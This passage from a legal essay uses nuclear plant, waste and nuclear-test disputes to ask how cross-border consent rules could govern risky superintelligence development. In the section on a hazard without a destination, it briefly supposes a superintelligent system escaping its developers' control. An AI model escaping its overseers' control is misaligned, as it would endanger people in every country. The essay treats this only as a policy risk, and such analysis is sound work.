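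Belgium also argued necessity, because it feared an electricity shortage. The directive allows exemptions in exceptional cases, but a government must show that the danger is reasonably likely and that the project is too urgent to wait for an assessment. It must also consider another form of assessment, publish what it finds and give the European Commission its reasons beforehand. Belgium hadn't informed the Commission of any exemption.

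Even so, the reactors didn't have to stop immediately. The EU court said that a national court could temporarily keep an unlawful extension in force if this was the only way to avert a genuine and serious threat to the electricity supply. In March 2020, the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled the 2015 law but preserved its effects until the end of 2022 at the latest, to give the country time to carry out the assessment and pass a new law. Belgium then did an assessment that included neighboring countries, and its parliament approved the extension again.

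People in the Netherlands were thus heard, but Doel 1 had already run for half of its ten-year extension before the Constitutional Court ruled. Closing the reactors would also have wasted the operator's recent, expensive upgrades. The case did more for people who live near future projects, because lawmakers in every EU country now know that a court can strike down a law they pass without an assessment.

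That threat depends on the EU's courts. Outside the EU, a government can more easily reject criticism of how its parliament makes law. The Aarhus Convention is a related treaty on the public's right to take part in environmental decisions. Solicitors Journal's *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance* reports that the treaty's compliance committee criticized Britain for failing to ensure that the public is routinely consulted on draft environmental legislation. Before the members met in November 2025, Britain announced that it would not endorse the findings.

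### How unlikely must an accident be?

Everyone agreed that an accident at Doel could affect the Netherlands. The dispute over Hinkley Point C, a two-reactor nuclear power station in the west of England, was about whether the possibility of a very unlikely accident gave other countries a right to know about the project at all.

Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in 2013 without notifying other countries under the Espoo Convention. The developer, EDF Energy, had said that significant effects abroad were "not considered likely", and the responsible minister agreed. Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, nevertheless published an expert statement, *Hinkley Point C* (2013), which drew on a model of how radioactive material from severe accidents would spread. The experts warned that calculated probabilities of rare accidents are only rough indicators, partly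 because the calculations leave out some hazards.

Britain's Court of Appeal dismissed a challenge by An Taisce, an Irish conservation charity, in August 2014. The Espoo Implementation Committee disagreed with the British government and found in 2016 that Britain had not met its obligations.

The disagreement was mainly about the word "likely". Suppose that a power station has a one in 100,000 chance of a severe accident during its lifetime, and that such an accident would have a 50% chance of contaminating another country. The overall chance of serious harm abroad is

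1/100,000 × 1/2 = 1/200,000.

If "likely" refers to this figure, Britain had a good case. The committee paid more attention to the 50%. It reasoned that a major accident is very unlikely, but that if one happens, significant harm abroad can be very likely. A government should therefore take the greatest care in deciding which countries to notify, using the precautionary principle and the available science.

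The committee's interpretation fits the treaty better. Governments put nuclear power stations on the treaty's list, and a station that runs normally rarely does significant harm to another country. If severe accidents were excluded because they are improbable, few stations would require notification, and there would have been little point in listing them.

Almost any large factory could do harm abroad in some very improbable accident, and a government can't write to its neighbors about every one. The convention's list partly solves this problem because governments have agreed in advance which kinds of activity deserve attention, but it doesn't specify which accidents at those sites to consider. The Joint Project, a network of European campaign groups and research institutes, argues in its *Non Paper Espoo Guidance* (2023) that a government can't rule out an accident solely because its probability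 falls below some threshold. Member governments tried to settle the matter in their 2020 guidance on aging reactors but couldn't agree, so they left each national authority to decide which accidents to exclude, in light of international safety standards.

The committee's finding against Britain had little immediate effect. In 2017, the committee asked Britain to consider refraining from further work at the site, according to The Consultation Institute's *UN asks UK to suspend work on Hinkley Point*. The member governments met in Minsk that June and endorsed none of the proposed compliance decisions, according to the environmental network Bankwatch. In a letter to Germany that July, the UK government (2017) noted this and denied any breach, but offered Germany a chance to comment on the environmental information. Two years later, the member governments adopted the committee's reasoning about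 unlikely accidents in a general decision on compliance.

The Aarhus committee had reached a similar conclusion. In June 2017 it issued findings on how Britain and Germany had handled public participation over Hinkley Point, according to an answer in Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017). The committee said that authorities must consider how bad an accident would be "even if the risk of an accident is very small", as quoted in The Consultation Institute's *UK censured for failing to abide by Aarhus Convention*. A British government spokeswoman replied that the station would have no significant adverse effect on any other country's environment.

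Britain didn't concede the argument, but it acted differently with Sizewell C, a nuclear station planned for the east coast. World Nuclear News' *UK sees no transboundary issues with Sizewell C* reports that Britain again saw no significant effects abroad but chose to inform the conventions' signatories anyway. Informing them took little effort and made another complaint less likely. Other governments still risk a complaint. Joint Project's *Lifetime extension of Tricastin-1 was found to be in non-compliance* (2025) describes a finding of non-compliance against France, whose regulator had extended the life of a reactor without a cross-border assessment. Member governments are due to consider that finding in December 2026.

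### Why waste needs consent and a reactor doesn't

Some international rules, including the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, let a country say no. In 1988, residents of Koko, a port in Nigeria, learned that thousands of drums of Italian toxic waste were sitting in a yard that an importer had rented from a local man for about $100 a month. Scandals like this one helped produce the convention the following year.

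The convention requires prior informed consent, which means that a shipment may go ahead only after the receiving state has been told about it and has agreed. The exporting country must notify the importing country in writing or make the exporter do so. The importing country can agree, agree with conditions, refuse or ask for more information. The exporting country may not let the shipment start until it has written consent and confirmation of a contract for handling the waste safely. Countries on the route also have a say. If an exporter ships waste illegally, the exporting country must normally ensure that somebody takes it back.

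The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 has a similar rule for living modified organisms, such as seeds or fish with altered genes. It applies to the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the importing country's environment. The importing country receives a description of the organism and a risk assessment, and normally has 270 days to decide. The exporter can't treat silence as consent. The country may refuse when the science is uncertain. Crops for eating or processing fall under a looser procedure.

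Consent is practical in these cases because the waste or seeds are going to a particular country. The exporter knows which government to ask and can hold the shipment at the port until it answers. A refusal protects only the country that refuses. If Ghana turns away a cargo, Germany can still accept it, so giving each country a veto over its own imports doesn't cause the paralysis that a worldwide veto over ordinary risks would. The exporting country may have to keep its own waste, but that seems fair, since its people presumably benefited from whatever produced it.

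A government's consent can still be a poor protection for the people who will live with the hazard, because the government may need the money or its officials may take bribes. An amendment to the Basel Convention, in force since 2019, therefore bans hazardous waste exports from a group of mostly rich countries to all others, even if the importing country agrees. The ban binds only the states that have accepted the amendment.

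The Cartagena Protocol is much weaker when an organism crosses the border by itself. Suppose a country releases modified mosquitoes to fight malaria and some fly into the country next door. The neighbor could have refused a shipment of the same insects, but the protocol gives it no veto over the release. The releasing country must take measures to prevent unintended spread, including requiring a risk assessment before the first release. If it learns of a release that may send the insects across the border and do significant harm, it must notify the countries at risk and consult them immediately, so that they can decide how to respond, including with emergency measures.

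A neighboring country needs protection just as much when the insects cross the border on their own as when they are imported, and may need it more. Governments gave it a veto over imports, where a veto was easy to operate and affected one trade at a time. They accepted only duties of care, warning and consultation for activities inside another country.

### A hazard without a destination

AI can affect other countries both as an import and through an accident abroad. A government can refuse to let a foreign company sell access to its AI system there, much as it can refuse a shipment of waste. But if a superintelligent system escaped its developers' control, a country that had banned the product would be in as much danger as one that had bought it. Import controls protect people from the ordinary misuse or failure of a product in their own market, but not from an accident where the product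 is developed.

The Espoo procedure is the closer model, but its present wording fits AI badly because AI development is not on its list of activities. Governments can agree to treat an unlisted activity as if it were listed, but the country where the activity would take place must consent. Large fossil-fuel power stations are listed, so a data center with its own gas plant might require notice to neighboring countries about the plant's emissions, but not about the AI being trained there.

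The convention also covers only harm that is "not exclusively of a global nature", which seems to leave out some effects of climate change. Norway could argue that an AI disaster would kill Norwegians in Norway, which is harm in a particular place. The state of origin could answer that the exclusion describes a disaster in every country at once. If that answer is right, the state of origin would not have to consult Norway about a project that might kill everybody, although it would have to do so for one that might kill thousands of Norwegians.

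A new agreement could correct this wording and keep much of the rest. The most useful lesson from Doel is that a legislature needs the evidence before it votes, including evidence about alternatives and about what remains unknown. For superintelligence, the evidence and the vote would have to come before training, because a dangerous system might do harm before its developer released it to the public. The Doel test for urgency would also be valuable. To claim an emergency, a government racing to build superintelligence before a rival would have to show that the threat was reasonably likely and that there was no time for an assessment.

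The committee's reasoning on Hinkley Point offers a way to handle improbable disasters. If an AI project could cause human extinction, that outcome would be certain to harm every country, so the same reasoning would require notifying all of them. Developers would still dispute whether extinction was possible. An agreed list of the most powerful types of AI project would avoid repeating that argument for each project, because any project of a listed type would need an assessment. Countries would still have to agree on what to list, and a country that hoped to build a certain type of project would have a motive to keep it off.

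Bilateral talks would not work well for a global risk. Belgium could discuss Doel with the Dutch, but a country planning a project that endangered everyone would have to hold talks with the 192 other members of the United Nations. One assessment could serve them all, because distance and wind direction wouldn't matter. They could also share experts, which would help countries that have few of their own. But if every government asked for different safeguards, the state of origin could use separate consultations to play them off against one another.

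Local hearings are hard to extend to the whole world. The Espoo Convention lets people in the areas likely to suffer harm comment, and if those areas are a few Dutch towns, officials can advertise a hearing and translate the documents. If the area is the whole world, the authority may receive millions of comments in hundreds of languages, and most people will never learn that they can send one. The authority could read a sample, but people whose objections went unread would hardly have been heard.

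These rules, like many of the precautions inside a nuclear power station, assume that people will survive an accident. The ESI-CIL Nuclear Governance Project's *Selected Documents Relevant to Transboundary Consultation on Nuclear Power Development* (2019) reprints the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires countries with reactors to give nearby states information for emergency planning, and requires nearby states without reactors to prepare and test their own plans. The Basel rule on taking back waste and the Cartagena rule on emergency measures also depend on someone being there to act after something goes wrong.

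When courts let a government correct its mistakes later, they assume that no irreversible harm will happen first. Almost five years passed between the Belgian law and its annulment, and the court still let the reactors run while the country did the missing assessment. This was tolerable because there was no disaster in the meantime and Belgium could have closed the reactors if the assessment had gone badly. AI developers can train several generations of models in five years. For a project that might cause extinction, a court would have to be able to stop the work before deciding who was right.

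Requiring consent would avoid this delay, because work couldn't begin until other countries had agreed. But under the Basel Convention, each government decides only about waste that would enter or cross its own territory, and a danger of extinction can't be limited to the countries that accept it. Brazil's refusal would therefore bind every other country too. If Brazil agreed, the developer's government would still have to ask Bolivia separately, because Brazil's consent wouldn't justify the danger to people there.

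## What did the dispute over atmospheric nuclear tests settle?

Governments have already exposed everyone on Earth to a danger without asking for consent. Between 1945 and 1980, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China carried out about 500 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the radioactive debris spread around the world. People in other countries petitioned the United Nations and sued in American courts, and Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. The atmospheric tests ended, but the court never decided whether they had been lawful.

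### How fallout reached everyone

A nuclear explosion produces hundreds of radioactive substances and carries them upward in a fireball. If the bomb explodes near the ground, it draws up soil or coral, and the heaviest particles fall downwind within hours. Finer debris in the lower atmosphere can circle the globe before rain brings it down. A powerful bomb pushes some of it into the stratosphere, where it may stay for years and slowly spread between hemispheres. People breathe the debris in or swallow it with milk, vegetables and water. According to UNSCEAR, the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, atmospheric tests exposed the world's population to more radiation than any other man-made source in the environment.

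To estimate the deaths, scientists add up everyone's doses and multiply the total by the risk per unit of dose. Körblein (2023), in *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing*, cites a total of 30 million person-sieverts, 50 times the figure for the Chernobyl reactor accident. A sievert is a unit of radiation dose, weighted for its effect on the body. By a widely used American estimate, each thousandth of a sievert adds about one chance in 20,000 of dying from cancer. The toll is then

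30 billion thousandths × 1/20,000 = 1.5 million deaths.

*Is it Safe?* (Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025), a study for Norwegian People's Aid, estimates that cancers caused by atmospheric nuclear tests will eventually kill at least two million people. About a quarter of them have already died. Most of the others have not been born, because much of the dose comes from carbon-14, which has a half-life of 5,730 years.

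Nobody can check this figure by counting, because cancer is common and doctors can't usually tell a case caused by fallout from any other. De Vathaire and Le Vu (1996), in *Cancer mortality in French Polynesia between 1984 and 1992*, found no excess of cancer that they could confidently attribute to France's 41 atmospheric tests there, but few people lived near the sites, and the records of many deaths were vague. The estimate also assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even when the dose is tiny. Some official bodies reduce the estimated risk by as much as half at low doses. Casey-Maslen and Østern's contributors argue that recent studies of nuclear workers and of children who had CT scans are evidence against this reduction. They also expect fallout to cause about as many deaths from heart disease and strokes as from cancer.

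The danger to any one person was small. *Internal Dose Estimates from Global Fallout* gives an average dose of 0.4 thousandths of a sievert per American from fallout that entered the body between 1952 and 2000. At the rate above, this adds about one chance in 50,000 of a fatal cancer, which falls between the limits of one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 that Hansson discusses. A general who called the risk to each person slight and a campaigner who said the tests would kill as many people as a major war could therefore both be telling the truth.

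### The islanders and the fishermen

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The explosion was equal to 15 million tons of TNT, about two and a half times what the designers had expected. Fallout came down on inhabited atolls to the east, and the Americans took two days or more to evacuate the people there. Some received around 175 roentgens over the whole body, enough to make them ill within days.

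The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the zone the Americans had told ships to avoid. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The United States later paid Japan $2 million without accepting legal liability. According to a February 1955 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, the fishermen's illness gave the public its first idea of how large the explosion had been. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, confirmed the size almost a year later.

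The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, so the islanders could complain to the Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised such territories. The United States was a member of the Council. In April 1954 the islanders petitioned the Council to have the tests stopped. If the tests were absolutely necessary, they asked for better precautions and for compensation. The Council did not stop the tests, and it rejected a further complaint in March 1956.

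The islanders and the fishermen had different grounds for claiming a say. The islanders lived under American rule but could not vote in American elections, so even the all-subjected principle supports their claim. The fishermen were on the open sea and owed the United States no obedience, so their claim depends on a principle that gives people a say because they are put in danger.

### Were the tests reasonable?

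In 1955 the *Yale Law Journal* published two opposing articles on whether the hydrogen bomb tests were lawful. Emanuel Margolis argued that they were not. No state owns the high seas, and he held that a state has only a few recognized powers there, which come from customary law or treaties. Treaties bind only the states that have joined them. In his view, neither source gave the United States the right to warn ships away from a huge area of the Pacific. He also thought the tests violated the UN Charter and the agreement under which the United States governed the test islands.

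Myres McDougal and Norbert Schlei answered that the tests were lawful measures of security. McDougal made much the same case in an editorial, *Hydrogen Bomb Tests and the International Law of the Sea*. He saw the law of the sea as a continuing process in which states make claims on the use of the sea and other states accept or resist them, rather than as a fixed list of permissions. He thought a claim should be judged by whether it was reasonable. Navies had long closed stretches of ocean for gunnery practice, and other ships accepted this because the closures were temporary and served a recognized purpose. The zones closed for the American tests were much larger, but in his view they also served a larger purpose, defending the free world against the Soviet Union.

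McDougal and Schlei were right that a rigid list would have condemned practices that nearly every seafaring country accepted. But what their standard allows depends heavily on who applies it. The United States decided that its own tests were reasonable, and a Soviet lawyer could have used the same argument to defend Soviet tests. Other governments could protest, but they could not make the United States accept their view of what was reasonable.

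The comparison with naval exercises also works only for the closed zone, which a captain who receives a warning can sail around using some extra fuel and time. People outside the zone, in cities such as Osaka or Nairobi, could not avoid fallout in the rain, and nobody had warned them when it was coming.

### A lawsuit "on behalf of all mankind"

In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling and others asked a federal court in Washington to stop the tests. The plaintiffs included American citizens and foreigners living abroad. The court heard their suit together with another, in which some of the plaintiffs were Marshall Islanders who said the tests threatened to destroy or contaminate their food.

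In *Pauling v. McElroy*, Judge Keech of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed both suits in July 1958. He held that the US Constitution did not protect foreigners living abroad, so they could not challenge the tests under it. He also held that the UN Charter, the trusteeship agreement and the freedom of the seas gave individuals no rights they could enforce in his court. Only governments could raise such complaints, through diplomacy. Even if the tests conflicted with those obligations, American judges would have to follow the later Act of Congress that authorized testing.

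The judge also weighed the harm the plaintiffs feared against the public interest. He found that they had neither clearly proved serious harm to themselves or the world nor shown that it outweighed national defense. This resembles the balancing that McDougal and Schlei recommended, but it set one nation's interests against possible injuries to everyone.

In *Pauling v. McElroy* (1960), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal on a broader ground. A person who sues must normally show an injury of their own, and the judges thought the 39 plaintiffs were protesting "on behalf of all mankind" against a risk they shared with people generally. On this reasoning, the more widely a danger spreads, the harder it is to find anyone who may challenge it in court. The owner of a well can sue a factory that poisons it, but if a government slightly poisons the whole atmosphere,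 nobody's injury differs enough from everyone else's to allow a suit.

The rule has the sensible purpose of leaving national policy to people whom voters can dismiss. Pauling and his allies sued again and lost again in *Linus C. Pauling v. Robert S. McNamara* (1964), decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Judge Warren Burger wrote that decisions of this type were "reviewable only by the electorate, not by the courts", and that the people could remove their representatives but not their judges. This is a good answer to the 115 Americans in the case, but it doesn't address the more than 100 foreigners, who couldn't vote American representatives out of office.

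The plaintiffs had anticipated another objection, that a court order would disarm one side in the Cold War, so they offered to accept an order that would take effect only if the Soviet Supreme Court issued a similar one. The American judges dismissed that request along with the rest, and thought the plaintiffs might be more interested in propaganda than in a ruling.

### Australia takes France to court

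In the earlier cases, foreigners sued a government in its own courts. In May 1973, Australia used the channel that Judge Keech had said was open only to governments and sued France at the International Court of Justice. New Zealand brought a parallel case. France had tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in six of the previous seven years, mostly at Mururoa, an atoll about 6,000 kilometers from the Australian mainland.

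The International Court of Justice's 1973 interim order in *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* lists Australia's claims. Australia said that its people, like all peoples, had a right to be free from atmospheric tests by any country. It also said that fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty and its right to decide whether its people would be exposed to artificial radiation. A third claim concerned pollution of the high seas and interference with ships and aircraft.

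Australia's attorney-general, Lionel Murphy, explained the second claim in the International Court of Justice's *Oral Arguments on the Request for the Indication of Interim Measures* (1973). He argued that the winds made it certain that French debris would reach Australia and enter people's bodies. Radiation is harmful, he said, and it is prudent to assume that no dose is completely safe. He cited an established principle that nobody should be exposed to artificial radiation without some benefit in return, and said each country must weigh the risks and benefits for its own people. On this argument, Australia did not have to prove how much damage the fallout had done, because the wrong was that France had decided for Australians.

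France refused to take part in the case. It had excluded disputes about national defense when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction in 1966, and it said that an older treaty Australia relied on had lapsed. It had already answered the substance of the complaint in a diplomatic note that February, pointing out that Australia's own radiation advisers had repeatedly found no danger to the population's health. Without proven damage, France saw no breach of international law, and it asked Australia to name the precise rule that forbade the tests.

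The two governments were partly arguing about different things. France treated fallout as a question of harm, for which a threshold makes sense, while Australia treated it as a question of permission. You would object if a neighbor secretly put medicine in your tea every morning, even if the neighbor could prove that it did you no harm. France could have replied that every country's chimneys and cars send small amounts of poison abroad, so a right to refuse any trace of foreign pollution would shut down industry everywhere. This is the paralysis objection again. Australia's best answer was that its people gained nothing from the French tests, while countries that pollute one another's air share in the benefits of industry.

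On 22 June 1973, the Court ordered by 8 votes to 6 that, until its final judgment, France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It reasoned that the evidence did not rule out irreparable damage to Australia. It did not adopt Australia's view that consent was enough to settle the matter, and it saw no need to protect the other rights Australia claimed.

The Court issued the order only six weeks after Australia applied, which showed that it could act quickly when a danger was imminent. But France held further tests that July and August and again in the summer of 1974, and Australia reported more fallout. Lawyers at the time disagreed about whether interim orders were binding. The Court ruled in 2001 that they are, but it still has no police to enforce them. An order that the developer's government could ignore would offer little protection against a project that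 might cause extinction.

### A judgment without an answer

While the case was pending, France began to say publicly that its atmospheric tests would end. In June 1974 the president's office said France would be ready to test underground once that summer's series was complete. In July the president told a press conference that this series would be the last in the atmosphere, and in October the defense minister said there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

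In December 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric testing. A state can create a legal obligation for itself by making a public promise with the intention of being bound, even if no other state accepts the promise or gives anything in return. The judges reasoned that Australia's real aim had always been to stop the tests, and since France was now obliged to stop them, the claim no longer had a purpose. The Court therefore did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful or whether the fallout was dangerous.

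Australia did benefit, because the Court treated remarks by French politicians as a binding commitment to the whole world after diplomacy had failed to obtain a promise. A government that wanted to reassure others about a dangerous technology could bind itself in the same way, without waiting for a treaty. But France stopped testing in the atmosphere when it no longer needed to test there. Its foreign minister told the UN General Assembly that French technology had advanced enough for testing to continue underground. A similar promise about superintelligence would not help other countries if the developer made it after finishing the dangerous work.

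Sir Garfield Barwick, the Australian chief justice, whom Australia had appointed to the bench for this case, objected to both the procedure and the result. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Garfield Barwick* (Barwick, 1974), he complained that the Court had told the parties to argue about jurisdiction and admissibility and had then decided a different point without hearing them on it. He also denied that the dispute was over. Australia still denied that France had a right to test, while France still claimed that right and even implied that it had it by promising not to use it.

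Four other judges, Onyeama, Dillard, Jiménez de Aréchaga and Waldock, wrote a joint dissent. They pointed out that Australia had asked for both a declaration that further tests would be unlawful and an order to stop them. At most, the French promise made the order unnecessary. They thought the Court had jurisdiction and should have decided whether the tests were lawful, though they did not say what the answer should have been.

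In 1974 the Court had not ruled on whether a country may legally expose others to radiation, and this mattered in 1995, when France resumed underground testing in Polynesia. New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its 1974 case. The Court refused by 12 votes to 3, The Independent reported, because the earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. New Zealand's prime minister, Jim Bolger, said the decision rested on "purely technical grounds" and had no bearing on the merits. He was right, but the technical point followed from the Court's choice in 1974 to rely on France's promise to stop atmospheric tests. New Zealand could not use that promise against underground tests, whereas a ruling on legality might have applied to them if they leaked.

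### If neither country's sovereignty ranks higher

One judge, Louis Ignacio-Pinto from Dahomey (now Benin), thought the Court should not have intervened, although he strongly opposed nuclear testing and wanted it prohibited. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto* (Ignacio-Pinto, 1973), he argued that existing law gave the Court no ground for the interim order. Australia appealed to sovereignty over its territory, and France to sovereignty over French Polynesia. International law did not rank one state's sovereignty above another's, so he saw no reason why France's should yield.

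Ignacio-Pinto's premise that the two countries' rights are equal is sound, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because equal rights give Australia no more reason to yield than France. In practice, one of them must. If a court declines to choose, the wind carries the fallout to Australia and France gets its way, so his position favors whichever country acts first. The rights also need not clash if each state may do as it likes on its own territory only as long as the effects stay there. France could have tested underground from the beginning without depositing fallout on Australia, but Australia could do nothing on its own territory to keep the fallout out.

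His second argument was that Australia's claim, by barring states from doing anything risky on their own territory, would let any state step in to prevent activities inside another. He saw this as permission to interfere in domestic affairs, which the UN Charter forbids the United Nations to do. The worry is reasonable, especially for small countries, because powerful states can easily find a danger in whatever a weak one is doing. A government that feared foreign AI research could use Australia's argument to justify sabotaging it.

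But Australia asked a court to rule on the tests, as one would want a worried neighbor to do, rather than sending its navy to Mururoa to stop them by force. A power to complain to judges is different from a power to intervene, and refusing to hear complaints may tempt states to act on their own. The objection is stronger against a rule that forbids every risk than against one limited to serious dangers that cross borders.

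Ignacio-Pinto thought international law left a state free to act, and made it owe reparation only after another state had clearly proved an injury. That no longer describes the law, since the 2001 articles on prevention and the Court's 2025 climate opinion both require states to take care beforehand. Waiting for proof of injury also works badly for fallout, because hardly any victim can prove what caused a particular cancer. France created a compensation scheme in 2010 for people harmed by its tests in Algeria and Polynesia. According to Casey-Maslen and Østern, only 2 of 1,026 successful claims came from Algerians, partly because of language barriers and the evidence required.

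The joint dissenters could answer Ignacio-Pinto without showing that he was wrong about the law. If no rule forbade the tests, the Court could have said so after a full hearing. They disagreed with him that the legality of the tests was a political problem, and saw it as a legal dispute like any other. Their view would have given Australia an answer, though possibly an unwelcome one. A ruling in France's favor would have signaled to every government that it could expose foreigners to radiation, so people who wanted the tests to stop may have been fortunate that the majority avoided the issue.

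### Maralinga, and who had agreed

In the 1950s, Australia had let Britain test nuclear weapons at Maralinga, in the South Australian desert. Ignacio-Pinto ended by arguing that Australia therefore had no standing to stop France from testing over French territory thousands of kilometers away.

Australia's help with British atmospheric tests in the 1950s damages one of its claims against France more than the other. Australia could hardly have believed at the time that every people had a right to be free from atmospheric tests by any country. But its claim to decide what radiation Australians were exposed to survives, because consenting to Britain's tests did not mean consenting to France's. If anything, by agreeing to the tests at Maralinga, Australia exercised the right that it later accused France of ignoring.

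It is harder to say whether the Australian government could agree to the tests on behalf of the people who lived around Maralinga. The land belonged to Aboriginal people who had never ceded it. IPPNW (2024), an international federation of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons, reports that people near atmospheric test sites, among which it lists the Australian outback, were often evacuated late or not at all, and that nobody told them about the effects. In May 1957, soldiers at Maralinga found an Aboriginal couple and their two children camped beside a bomb crater. Most Aboriginal people could not vote in federal elections until 1962, so they had little part in choosing the government that agreed to the tests.

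Australia's voters had authorized their government to act, but the electorate included few of the people in most danger. Those people lived in Australia under Australian law, so their exclusion was a failure of democracy at home. Casey-Maslen and Østern find a similar pattern elsewhere. All nine present-day states where atmospheric tests took place include land taken from Indigenous peoples, and the harm fell disproportionately on Indigenous and colonized peoples.

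The Marshall Islanders later faced a related problem when their government took over their claims against the United States and settled them in a wider agreement between the two countries. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *John v. United States*, Congress approved this in 1985 as a "full and final settlement" and barred American courts from hearing such claims. People from Bikini still sued for the loss of their property. This time a government had at least given up the claims of its own citizens, but it did so for all of them, including those who would rather have gone to court.

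Even if a dangerous technology required other countries' agreement, somebody would still have to check whom each government represented. A rule requiring only the host government's consent would have allowed the British nuclear tests at Maralinga, because the Australian government agreed to them.

### Are the tests a precedent?

The atmospheric tests are a very weak precedent for a government that wants to impose a global risk today, even though five countries exposed everyone to fallout for decades and no international court condemned them. Many governments protested, so the practice hardly became customary law. France promised to stop without conceding that the tests were illegal, but the Court didn't hold that they were legal either. The law on prevention has also developed a good deal since 1974.

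Opponents of a dangerous project can cite the interim order to show that a court may ask a state to hold back before anyone has proved damage. The case offers them little else, because the judges never ruled that a state needs foreign consent. The end of atmospheric testing also doesn't prove that foreign protests are enough to stop a determined government. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union accepted a ban on atmospheric tests in 1963, but they could still test underground. A developer with no safer way to reach its goal would be harder to persuade.

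Fallout was also a much smaller danger. The project in the earlier examples, which had a 1% chance of killing everyone, would expose each person to about 500 times the risk that an average American faced from the fallout dose described above. And even if fallout does kill two million people over thousands of years, there will be survivors to bring claims and learn from the mistake. A person could therefore think that France was entitled to test and still deny that any country may risk human extinction.

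### What legislatures had approved

Elected legislatures paid for many of the tests, but the records of these cases don't show that any of them voted on whether foreigners should bear the fallout. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 authorized work on nuclear weapons in general terms. The president approved the 1958 series, and officials informed a joint committee of Congress. Congress had repeatedly funded the tests while knowing that scientists disagreed about the effects of fallout, and Judge Keech held that this funding confirmed that the Act permitted them.

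Under American law, repeated funding is reasonable evidence of what Congress wanted, but it is weaker evidence that Congress had considered people abroad. A member who votes for a large defense budget may be thinking about the Soviet army or jobs at home, and cannot approve the weapons while rejecting the fallout. If Congress funded a superintelligence project year after year, a court could similarly find that Congress had authorized it, even though no member had ever voted on the danger to other countries.

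Secrecy made informed approval even harder. The Atomic Energy Commission took almost a year to confirm the size of Castle Bravo. *Experiment in Annihilation* (Laurents, 1954) gave an early public account of the hydrogen bomb and the problems with its testing. Harold Shapiro wrote the essay under a pseudonym because he feared persecution during the anti-communist campaigns of the time. Someone once read its opening lines aloud in Congress without naming the source.

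According to Murphy's argument at The Hague, a French military funding law for 1971 to 1975 authorized the continued development of the nuclear force. The French Parliament had thus voted for the weapons program, but on 2 May 1973 a minister simply informed it that the tests would go ahead as planned despite protests from Australia and other countries.

The French Parliament had also once approved a way to challenge such a program. Australia noted in its written argument that both chambers had voted to join a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, the Senate unanimously, in March 1931. Australia used this treaty to bring its case, but France said it had lapsed. In January 1974, with the case still under way, France withdrew from the treaty and ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction.

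At The Hague, France relied on national defense, the lack of proven damage and the absence of a rule against the tests. None of these arguments depended on a parliamentary vote. Congress's approval mattered more in Washington, where judges cited it as a reason for refusing to review American tests. They applied this reasoning to Marshall Islanders as well as Americans, although the islanders could not vote in congressional elections.

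## What does treaty ratification add to a national vote?

A parliament can't accept a danger on behalf of people in other countries, but their own governments might be able to, usually by treaty. If a dangerous project went ahead under a treaty that Brazil had ratified, the project's defenders could say that Brazilians had agreed to it through their own institutions, which they couldn't say after only a vote in Washington or London. The strength of that claim depends on how Brazil came to ratify the treaty and what would have happened if it had refused.

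### From signature to entry into force

Diplomats negotiate a treaty, and legislators often see the text only when it is finished. A minister or ambassador then signs it. Signing a major treaty usually doesn't commit the state to carry it out, but the state should do nothing to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to join. After obtaining whatever approval its constitution requires, the government ratifies the treaty, normally by giving a formal document to the government or organization that looks after it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines ratification as the act by which a state establishes "its consent to be bound".

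A state that has ratified a treaty may still have to wait for others before it takes effect. The Vienna Convention needed 35 members. Britain ratified it in June 1971, but it entered into force only in January 1980, according to the British government's printed edition (FCDO, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, 1980).

A legislature's approval of a treaty covers only its own state. When the US Senate approves a treaty with Brazil, it doesn't accept the treaty on behalf of Brazilians. Brazil's own congress has to do that. Foreign consent to a project therefore consists of separate national approvals, and a larger majority in one country can't make up for a missing approval in another. Under the general rule in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that hasn't consented to it.

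Suppose 150 countries ratified a treaty permitting a superintelligence project and Bolivia did not. Bolivia would not have agreed to the project, and would keep any legal complaint it had before. If the treaty instead banned the project and the developer's country did not ratify it, the ban would not bind that country, but customary law, including the no-harm rule, still would.

### Thirty-four senators and 21 sitting days

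In the United States, the president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators present before ratifying a treaty. The House of Representatives has no vote. With all 100 senators present, 34 can block a treaty, and if they came from the 17 least populous states, they would represent about 25 million people, or 7% of Americans and 0.3% of humankind. Opposition never divides exactly by state population, but the rule still makes it harder for the United States to accept a joint restriction than to pass an ordinary law. Presidents often avoid the two-thirds requirement by making executive agreements instead.

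British ministers negotiate and ratify treaties themselves. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, they must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it. If neither House objects in that time, they can ratify it without a parliamentary vote.

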